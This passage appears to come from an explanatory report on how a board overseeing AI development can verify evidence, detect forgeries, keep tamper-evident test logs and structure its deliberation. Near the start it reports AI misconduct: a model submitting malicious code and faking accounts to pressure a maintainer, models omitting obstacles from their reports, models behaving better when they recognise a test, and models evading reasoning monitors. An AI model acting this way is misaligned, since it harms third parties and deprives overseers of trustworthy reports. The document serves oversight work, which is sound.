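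In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

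A maintainer who decides which code to accept is one person rather than an oversight body, but the tactic is similar to the one in the emails about water heaters. In both cases, invented people press someone to approve something. In this documented case, an AI system chose the method itself while pursuing a task, without a human propagandist.

The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), bears more directly on models as witnesses. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. That answer would have reassured a director who had only asked the question, but it is not evidence of how the model will act if it would give the same answer whether or not it would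 attack.

Models can also leave things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the company's new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions may not be deliberate, so they are not necessarily information attacks, but they can mislead a board in the same way as selective framing. For example, an agent could truthfully report that it reviewed a model's safety logs and found no problems, without mentioning that a third of the logs were missing.

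#### When a model recognises the test

In the institute's replay, the newer Claude models attacked less often and remarked more often that they were being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Fewer attacks could mean that a model has improved, that it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, or both.

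The board's 20 test runs, which an unsafe model should fail 30% of the time and a safe one 10%, show how much this could matter. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It now fails only 0.2 × 30% = 6% of runs, or about one in 20. Directors who read one failure in the usual way get a likelihood ratio of:

(0.3/0.1) × (0.7/0.9)^19 ≈ 0.025

Their estimate of the danger falls from 50% to about 2%, though the model would still fail 30% of the time in ordinary use. Suppose instead that the directors know about the 80%, and assume that it applies to safe models as well. They then expect failure rates of 6% and 2%:

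(0.06/0.02) × (0.94/0.98)^19 ≈ 1.4

That takes them to 58%, barely above where they started. These directors know they have learned very little from the tests. In practice, nobody can give them a reliable figure for how often a model recognises a test, and any count would miss a model that recognises one without saying so.

An AI system might also try to persuade its overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a model with harmful goals could do this to the people who audit it. Their experiments are only indirect evidence, because the researchers told the models what to argue for and the listeners were not auditors. But the experiments do show that models can persuade people, and that listeners cannot easily tell from the conversation which claims are false.

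### Using AI to check evidence and help people agree

A model that can write 20,000 letters can also read them. An agency could use one to group together letters that make the same argument in different words, and to pick out the few that contain new information. The air regulator's staff found their suspect emails by examining language patterns and metadata, which is work that software can do on every message. (Whether software can reliably tell that a machine wrote a letter is a separate question, and a harder one.)

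The persuasion research includes an example of AI checking claims at scale. To measure how accurate their models had been, Hackenburg and colleagues had another model with web search rate 466,769 claims in their 2025 project. On a sample that professional fact-checkers also rated, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84. A board's staff could never check hundreds of thousands of claims by hand, and a typical meeting pack contains far fewer.

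This works best on claims that outsiders have already written about. A search would have turned up no FDA clearance for the GAO's fake device and no trace of the Tasmanian cases. It would not expose an altered figure in a developer's private test log, because there is no other copy online to compare it with. A checking model may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the document. *Generative Gap Filling* found agreement between different model families, so this concern is more than theoretical. A board can check legal citations without a language model by looking up each case in a court database.

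Other researchers have used AI to help divided groups find a position they can share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them and selects the one likely to win most support. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

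The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their opinions also tended to move closer together afterwards. The winning statements gave weight to minority views instead of just restating the majority view. The preference is modest, but the system can serve many groups at once, and good human mediators are scarce.

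These groups were discussing policy questions on which people legitimately differ, and nobody was feeding them false evidence. A board deciding whether a model is dangerous needs a correct answer more than a popular one. If the directors who each saw only part of the test record wrote down only their conclusions, a mediating system might just choose a position between them. The system could be much more useful if every director had to list the runs she had seen, because it could then merge the lists.

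A mediating system also makes all seven directors rely on a single source for their shared draft. If the system omits an inconvenient fact, through error or tampering, the fact is missing for all of them at once. A board could guard against this by circulating the members' original statements with the draft, so that a director who had seen five failures could check that the draft included all five.

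## Checking evidence before a decision

A seven-member board might receive a forged memo two days before it votes on whether to halt a model. In the memo, the head of safety seems to admit exaggerating the model's dangers. The directors could search the wording for signs of forgery, but the forger chose the wording and may have made it convincing. They will usually learn more by finding out where the memo came from and comparing it with records the forger could not change.

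### Five steps and what each one misses

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who supplied the item | A stranger using a colleague's name | An honest colleague passing on a forgery |
| Preserve the original | Changes after the item arrived | Changes before it arrived |
| Trace its handling | A gap in which someone could have altered it | A false document with a complete history |
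| Seek an independent source | A claim that conflicts with someone else's records | A claim about which nobody else has records |
| Record what remains unverified | A guess that would later pass for a fact | Anything nobody thought to question |

To find out who supplied the memo, a director should phone the head of safety on a number the company already holds, not one printed in the memo, and ask whether she wrote it. Her answer won't settle the matter, because she would deny writing a forged memo but might also deny writing a genuine one that was embarrassing. The director should also ask the colleague who circulated the memo how he got it, and trace it back to the first person who had it.

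Someone should save the file exactly as it arrived and work only on copies. A screenshot keeps the words but loses the metadata, the stored details such as when someone created the file and with what software. A file's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people did to it. The part of that record that lists who held the file and when is called the chain of custody. A gap in the chain means that someone could have altered the file, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

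A source is independent of the one it checks if their errors have different origins. Here, the company's mail server might hold a copy of what the head of safety really sent. Outside records helped expose the Moscow alterations and the Niger forgeries, but a private conversation described in a memo may have no other record.

The board's papers could then state that the memo was sent from her account on Tuesday and that nobody has confirmed she wrote it. Without the second point, a later reader may assume she did.

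These steps test only the items the board has received, so they can't expose selective framing. Directors also have to ask what else exists.

### What a flag from a detector means

Software that flags likely forgeries looks like a shortcut. Say 2% of the documents a board receives are forgeries, and a detector flags 90% of the forgeries but also 10% of the genuine documents. Out of 1,000 documents, 20 are forgeries and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 genuine ones. The chance that a flagged document is a forgery is therefore only:

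18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

The board could run a second check of the same quality on everything the first one flagged. How much that helps depends on how independent the two checks' errors are.

| Second check | Forgeries flagged | Genuine documents flagged | Chance that a flagged document is a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Always repeats the first result | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Repeats it half the time, otherwise independent | 17 | 54 | 24% |
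| Fully independent | 16 | 10 | 62% |

*Results for 1,000 documents. With two checks, a document counts as flagged only if both flag it.*

If two detectors were trained on the same examples, the figure may be closer to 24% than to 62%. A phone call to the supposed author is likely to be more independent of the first detector than a second piece of software would be. Requiring two flags also catches fewer forgeries, 81% instead of 90%.

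The probability that a document is forged before it is tested matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If an anonymous memo arrives the day before a vote and the directors already think it 30% likely to be a forgery, a single flag from the detector raises that to 79%. So a detector is more useful for checking documents the board already has some reason to doubt than for screening everything.

A forger who can use the same detector can keep revising a document until it passes. If this reduces the share of forgeries caught to 10%, the detector flags forged and genuine documents at the same rate. A flagged document is then 2% likely to be a forgery, the same as any other document.

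### How well people and software spot fakes

Most people do far worse than the detector in the example. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers by Alexander Diel and colleagues, about 86,000 participants told real from synthetic media correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 57% for video and 52% for text. If 2% of documents were forged and a director judged both forged and genuine ones correctly 55% of the time, only 2.4% of the documents she identified as forgeries would be forged.

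Training can help people detect particular kinds of fakes. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an Australian National University study that taught people to look for six characteristics of AI-generated faces. Some participants reached "near-perfect accuracy". However, the result concerns faces, and the makers of image generators may remove those characteristics in later versions.

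Detection software has often done worse on real cases than in the laboratory. Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes, which are convincing synthetic images, video or audio, circulating online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored much lower on this collection than on earlier benchmarks, with a standard accuracy score falling by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. These figures show that laboratory results can mislead, but they may not reflect today's products, because both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then.

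Some AI companies instead put an invisible watermark in what their systems generate. In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check an image or video for its SynthID watermark. The site detects only media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). When Novak asked Google's Gemini about an AI-generated picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot, it incorrectly answered that someone had added the mascot to a real photograph. OpenAI offers a similar checker for images and audio made with its own tools. A positive result is informative, but a negative one doesn't rule out other companies' tools or forgery without AI.

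These tools also can't show a board that mostly reads text whether a document is true, only whether AI was likely used to write it. The head of safety may have used a chatbot to draft an honest memo, and someone else may have typed a false one by hand.

### Signed content credentials

Another approach is to label genuine files when someone makes them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for these labels. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), each file carries a manifest, a signed set of statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023.

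When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the same file. The camera puts the hash in the manifest with statements such as the date, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A program called a validator can later recompute the hash and check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If somebody has changed a protected part of the picture, the new hash almost certainly won't match the one in the manifest.

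A valid signature means that nobody has changed the signed statements, but the statements may have been false from the start. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the recorded scene is true. For example, if an executive used a certified camera to photograph a screen showing only the 10 clean test runs out of 20, the photo's signature would still be valid.

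Credentials are also optional, and screenshots and most uploads strip them, so their absence means very little. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can replace a manifest with one containing different statements.

The system has also had technical problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without detection. They also changed the recorded location of a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A board that reopened a decision after a year could therefore find that genuine evidence no longer passes validation.

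A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one certified validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Two directors who checked the image with different validators could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, even without an attacker sending them different files.

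They advise against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence or other high-stakes uses. Version 2.3, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 in April addressed none of the rest. A valid credential is still useful as one piece of evidence among several, particularly if the board can also get the original file from whoever made it.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

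Test results are usually a growing list of records, not a photograph. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes to such a list. The simplest version is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash 1 = H(run 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1, run 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, run 3)

The latest hash is the head of the log. If an executive changes run 7 from a failure to a pass, the seventh hash changes and so does every later one. A director who wrote down the head after run 20 will find that it no longer matches. But if nobody outside the company kept a copy, the executive can recompute the whole chain and leave no trace.

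Checking a hash chain means reading all of it, so larger logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree. With eight runs, the software hashes each run, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, two and finally one, which is the head. To prove that run 3 is in the log, the company supplies the hash of run 4, the combined hash of runs 1 and 2, and the combined hash of runs 5 to 8. A director can use these and run 3 itself to recompute the head and check whether it matches the one she was given earlier. The supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and a log of a million runs needs only about 20 of them.

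A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains a shorter one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a director kept the head when the log had four runs, and the log now has eight. The company gives her the combined hash of runs 5 to 8. She combines it with her old head, and if the result matches the new head, nobody has altered or removed the first four runs.

#### Catching two histories

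A dishonest company could still keep two logs. It might show some directors a log of 20 runs with five failures and the others a log of 20 runs with none. Each log would be internally consistent, so every proof a director checked would verify against the log that director saw.

The directors can catch this by comparing heads. If the company has signed two different heads for a log of 20 runs, the signatures prove that it presented two versions of the log, just as signed orders expose a treacherous commander in the Byzantine generals problem. If one director's log has 20 runs and another's has 25, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two, which the company won't be able to produce if the logs conflict. Directors can also have outside observers collect and compare the heads that different people have received.

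Heads are easier to compare than evidence because a typical head is only a string of 64 characters and reveals nothing useful about the test results. A director who had heard that a colleague might be disloyal could read hers out without giving away anything confidential.

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued hundreds of false certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Chrome now rejects publicly trusted certificates without proof of logging. This is good evidence that the technique works on a very large scale, but it works partly because website owners have a reason to look for false entries.

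#### Could an AI developer log its safety tests?

A developer's testing software could write a log entry before each run, recording the test, the time and a hash of the model, and add the result when the run finished. Every day, the company would send the log's head to the board's lawyer and an outside evaluator. If an executive then dropped a failed run, its entry would remain in the log without a result. A director who had received only ten of twenty runs could see from the log's length that there were ten others.

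The log would not stop someone from entering a false result, and it would not reveal tests that staff ran on a separate copy of the model and never logged. The hash of the model helps detect whether someone tested a safe version and released a different one, provided that someone independent can check which version customers are using.

No major AI developer appears to have announced that it keeps its safety-test records this way. Some companies use related methods for software. Apple, for example, keeps a public append-only log of fingerprints of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle some AI requests from Apple devices. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs AI safety benchmarks inside secure hardware and produces a signed record of which model and test it used. Such records would make it harder to invent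 a result, but a company could still choose which signed results to show the board unless every run was logged from the start.

### The US rule on deepfakes

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording in court needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises it is usually enough. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a paper that questions this system's assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for it to work.

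The advisory committee on the Federal Rules of Evidence has discussed deepfakes since 2023. In 2025 it kept a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve in case a problem emerged, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the working draft of September 2026, under which someone who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough to show this, because a good fake can fool someone who was there.

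The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support the initial challenge. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. As Brinsa points out, at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording.

A board could borrow this procedure. The first stage prevents a member from dismissing a genuine warning by calling it a fake, and the second requires anyone who relies on a suspicious document to defend it. With the detector in the earlier example, the probability of forgery would be only 16% after one flag, which is a poor basis for a challenge, but 62% after two independent flags.

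On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She said no universal check exists because each company has its own watermark. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said people cannot tell media made by recent models from authentic material. Both work on watermarks or content credentials, so they know the subject well but have some interest in promoting labels over detection. Norder's claim is stronger than the evidence on trained observers supports, at least for faces.

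Rulemakers have few cases to draw on. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) said that a party had challenged a recording or photograph in their court as a deepfake. This figure doesn't measure the share of exhibits challenged, and it leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case mentioned in the survey, an informant's fabricated recordings helped get a person indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

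The committee has not approved the draft. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that it agreed in May 2026 to delay action on AI evidence while it studied the survey and organised a symposium. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Judges are still using the existing Rule 901.

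### When people dismiss genuine evidence as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then read such a denial from the politician involved. When the scandal was presented as text, the denial raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It was largely ineffective against video, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, and the public has seen much better fake videos since. A board mostly gets its evidence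 as text, the format in which the false denials worked.

Fakes can also spread doubt directly. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Only 16% believed that Obama had said it, but 33% were unsure. Among those who saw the full video, which revealed the trick, 27.5% were unsure, compared with 35% to 37% of those who saw a shorter clip without the explanation. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. Such doubt would be more likely to deadlock a board than to lead it to a wrong decision.

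Warning people about deepfakes may make this worse. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in two survey experiments that general warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos and made them more likely to think real ones were fake. The Australian training is more promising because it taught people what to look for. None of these experiments involved an oversight body, and participants could not consult colleagues or request the original file.

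Courts have such procedures, and the examples so far are fairly reassuring. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa Supreme Court decision in a sexual abuse case. The defence argued that AI could have made a video of the crime, but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it. The victim had recognised her room, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to admit the video. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) cites an Ontario court that accepted deepfake technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims about police camera footage. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, most US federal judges would also give little weight to a bare claim of "deepfake".

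Detectors can give a false denial some apparent support. Say an executive runs a genuine warning from an employee through ten detectors, each of which wrongly flags 10% of genuine documents. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The executive can then show the board that one result and keep quiet about the other nine. To prevent this, the board should choose its checks before anyone sees the results and record all of them.

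### What checking costs

In the detection example, the software flagged 116 documents. If a person needs half a day to check each one, checking them all takes 58 working days, 49 of them spent on genuine documents. Someone who benefits from the default could submit dubious documents just to create this work. The board can reduce it by first checking only the documents that could change someone's vote. If every director would vote to halt the model whether or not the memo was genuine, they can vote first and check it later.

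Checking also moves trust from the person who supplied the evidence to whoever verifies it. According to Government Technology, digital forensics expert Hany Farid has suggested that AI companies store a hash of every image they generate, so that a court can ask them whether an image is theirs. The court would then depend on those companies to keep complete records and answer honestly, and it would learn nothing about images made with software that people run on their own computers. Brinsa worries that whoever holds a file's history will have the advantage in a dispute. When an AI developer is under scrutiny, the developer itself usually holds that history.

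The most serious harm from checking evidence may fall on whistleblowers, because the details that prove where a document came from can also identify who leaked it. In 2017 the news site The Intercept asked the US government to verify a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Officials saw creases in the copy, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. Only six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Investigators might have found her anyway, but the attempt to check the document let them start looking sooner.

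A board can reduce the risk of exposing a source by having an outside lawyer confirm that the source works where she says she does, and report only that to the directors. It can also ask the company for a whole month of test records, so that the request doesn't reveal which record the source disclosed.

A tamper-evident log would also help here. An employee could anonymously send the board the record of a failed test run with its inclusion proof. The directors could then confirm that the record was in the company's own log without knowing who had sent it. But if only three people had access to that record, the executive might still work out who sent it.

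## How rules for discussion and voting limit the damage

A board can authenticate every document it receives and still decide badly if the directors who hold the important ones never mention them, or if the voting rule favours the attacker. Rules about who reads what, who speaks first and how many votes a motion needs can prevent some of these failures. Researchers have tested many of the discussion rules, though mostly on people choosing hypothetical job candidates. The case for particular voting rules rests largely on models.

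### One file, and a record of private approaches

The simplest rule is to give every director the same evidence. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. All 19 groups whose members had read all the information chose correctly, compared with 40 of the 116 groups whose members had each read a different part.

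A shared file would stop the executive in the voting model from sending "safe" to four directors and "danger" to three, but the executive could still put the same false report in everybody's copy, which could prevent 43% of needed halts. The executive might also withhold part of the file. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a director can then ask a court to order access to the company's records.

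Directors also need a rule for information they receive outside the file. A director who gets a call from an executive about a coming vote should add a note of the call to the file, along with anything the executive sent her. The US Federal Communications Commission has a similar rule for many of its proceedings. Anyone who lobbies a commissioner in person must file a public summary of what they said, usually within two business days. Because the lobbyist writes the summary, the commissioner still has to check it against her memory of the meeting.

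### Write first, reveal later

Before the meeting, each director could write down a probability that the model is dangerous, her evidence for it and anything she has heard privately. This records what she thought before a confident colleague spoke. It's better not to ask for a vote yet, because people tend to stick with the option they first preferred.

The estimates should also stay sealed for a while. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) reports four experiments in which people who learned at the start what their colleagues favoured were less likely to find the best option. In three of them, the preferences were invented. The fourth used 60 real groups of three, according to *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010). Groups that opened by exchanging preferences shared less of the necessary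 information and made worse decisions, apparently because members paid less attention to the evidence. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

The directors could therefore go through the evidence before opening the estimates. Deciding whether to attach names is harder. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of this research, notes that anonymity can reduce the pressure to conform but can also hide free-riding and self-interest. A board that suspects one of its members could have its lawyer keep the names and release them after the vote.

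#### Delphi rounds

In the Delphi method, members send written estimates and reasons to a coordinator, who circulates them without names. Everyone then revises their estimates, and the cycle usually repeats for several rounds. The method's developers at the RAND Corporation tested it in 1968 on groups of 11 to 30 students, who answered about 350 almanac questions. Face-to-face discussion more often than not made the groups' estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback tended to improve them.

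Later results were mixed. In trials up to the late 1990s, Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but they did not consistently beat other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) compared Delphi and two other structured methods with ordinary meetings, using 227 participants and ten factual questions. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy, though Delphi did better than the meetings on two questions and about as well on the other eight.

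None of the participants in that experiment held information that the others lacked, so it doesn't test how well people share such information, which is what a divided board most needs to do. Directors who have seen different test runs would have to exchange the runs as well as their probabilities. An attacker would also have reason to target the coordinator, because whoever edits the reasons can leave some out.

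### Remedies for poor sharing

Telling people to share more does little to stop a group from focusing on facts everyone already knows. In 1989 Garold Stasser, Laurie Taylor and Coral Hanna asked some groups to hold back their preferences and concentrate on recalling the facts. Six-person groups given these instructions mentioned 23% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 13% in groups without them. But they also mentioned 67% of the facts that everybody knew, compared with 45%, so the gap between the two kinds of facts widened.

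Training had a similar weakness. In 1994 James Larson and colleagues taught groups to plan their discussion and watch for common mistakes. The trained groups discussed more unique information but still chose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Making people answer for their decision may even make the discussion worse. When another team told participants that a panel would question each of them afterwards, the groups focused less on unique information, perhaps because the members were nervous. Regulators and directors often work under similar pressure to answer for their decisions.

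Assigning expertise has worked somewhat better. Dennis Stewart and Stasser told some groups which member knew most about which candidate, and those groups recalled 42% of the unique facts, compared with 26% in other groups. In a later experiment the gain was much smaller, 34% against 29%. Groups solving a murder mystery were more likely to name the right suspect if every member knew who held extra clues about which suspect. Telling only the members who held the clues made no difference.

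A board could assign directors to specific subjects, such as test logs, incident reports and staff complaints, and announce this to everyone. Assigning two directors to each subject would be safer than assigning one, because an attacker would know whom to mislead. Asking the board to rank every option might also help. Andrea Hollingshead found in 1996 that face-to-face groups decided better when they had to rank all the options than when they only had to pick the best, though groups working by computer did not benefit.

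### Real and assigned disagreement

In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, disagreement was more useful than any of these instructions. Only two of the 28 groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate went on to choose the right one.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
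| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one or more was right | 62% |
| Everyone had read all the information | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked about 70% longer than groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. Having one dissenter in a group of three helped as much as having all three members favour different options. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985, but they tried to create disagreement indirectly, through the information sheets, which worked poorly.

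An attacker who sends directors conflicting reports therefore risks starting an argument that makes them examine the evidence more closely. But nobody was lying to the groups in this experiment, and directors who suspect one another might argue for just as long and learn less.

Many organisations assign a devil's advocate to oppose whatever the group seems to favour. In 2006 Tobias Greitemeyer and colleagues told each member of some groups to argue for a different candidate. These groups shared more of the information that only one member had, but did not make better choices. Brian Waddell, Michael Roberto and Sukki Yoon found in 2013 that a devil's advocate did improve decisions, but also increased personal friction. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that assigned arguments often persuade listeners less than sincere ones, possibly because people present them less confidently.

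Friction between directors does serious harm to a board that an attacker is trying to split. Instead of assigning a critic, the chair could use the sealed estimates to see who really disagrees, and ask the director furthest from the majority to present her evidence first. An assigned critic may still be useful if everybody agrees.

### Agreeing on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand which results would change their minds. Suppose two directors disagree about whether the model with five failures in 20 runs is unsafe. They could order 50 new runs and agree to halt the model if ten or more fail. If an unsafe model fails 30% of runs and a safe one 10%, they would halt a safe model about 2% of the time and leave an unsafe one running about 4% of the time. Each director could send an observer, so neither would have to trust the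 other's account of the results.

Some disputes are harder to test. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of structured discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the risk had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups understood each other's reasons better, but much of their disagreement concerned events decades away. A board deciding about one model is more likely to find a test that both sides accept.

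Joint fact-finding extends this approach to the organisation under scrutiny. The company and its critics choose an expert together and agree on which questions the expert will answer and which records the expert will see. This might have helped in the dispute over the Moscow laboratory, where RUSADA complained that it never saw some of the whistleblower's files. An expert accepted by both sides could perhaps have examined them without exposing the source. The evidence for joint fact-finding comes mainly from case studies, which can't show what would have happened without it.

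### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. Analysts list possible explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favour the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies.

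Intelligence agencies have taught this method widely, but it has done poorly in controlled tests. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 analysts, half of whom had trained in the method. The analysts used 12 clues to estimate which of four invented tribes a detained person belonged to. Those who used the method were much better at judging which clues were useful, but their final estimates were no more accurate. The probabilities they gave the four tribes added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

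Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's four figures so that they added up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Some of that gain is automatic, since averaging removes extremes even from random guesses. A board could do the same with its sealed estimates, provided all the directors had read the same file.

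In another trial, with 191 law students, the method made no difference to how participants gathered evidence or judged a suspect's guilt, and only about a third of those taught it reported using the table. Dhami and colleagues tested the table on 161 university staff and students. Turning it round, so that the explanations ran down the side, reduced the bias, but Heuer's layout did not. They also found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts didn't show the bias in the first place.

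Nobody in these trials planted evidence. Counting inconsistencies could help an attacker, because ten trivial forged emails might outweigh one decisive test log. Analysts can reduce this risk by weighing how credible each item is, as Heuer recommended, but the result then depends on the same judgement that the table was meant to constrain.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety argument

Outside reviewers can bring sincere disagreement that an organisation's own members lack. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of that argument by an outside team of six, who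 each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their concerns, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined its scope, described ways the model could cause severe harm and compared these with DeepMind's assumptions. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, and in each it argued that an important part of the safety case was unjustified. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

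The team found important gaps in the safety case, which did not define severe harm or make clear whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. The team also judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack the dangerous abilities in real use. It attributed these shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, which clarified their thinking but didn't produce directly useful results. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show that this procedure finds more problems than six careful people would find without it. A single round took about four person-months, which is too long for a board that has to decide within a week. A board would do better to commission such a review well before a launch.

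### When the accused should answer

A person or company facing an accusation often knows where to find evidence that would disprove it, if any exists. Before a final vote, the board should give them the specific claims and the evidence behind them, leaving out details that would identify a source, and put their answer in the shared file. An answer that points to a record someone else holds can settle the matter, while a bare denial adds little because guilty people deny things too. If the board skips this step, its decision may later be overturned, as when a tribunal set aside the OPCW's sanctions against Whelan.

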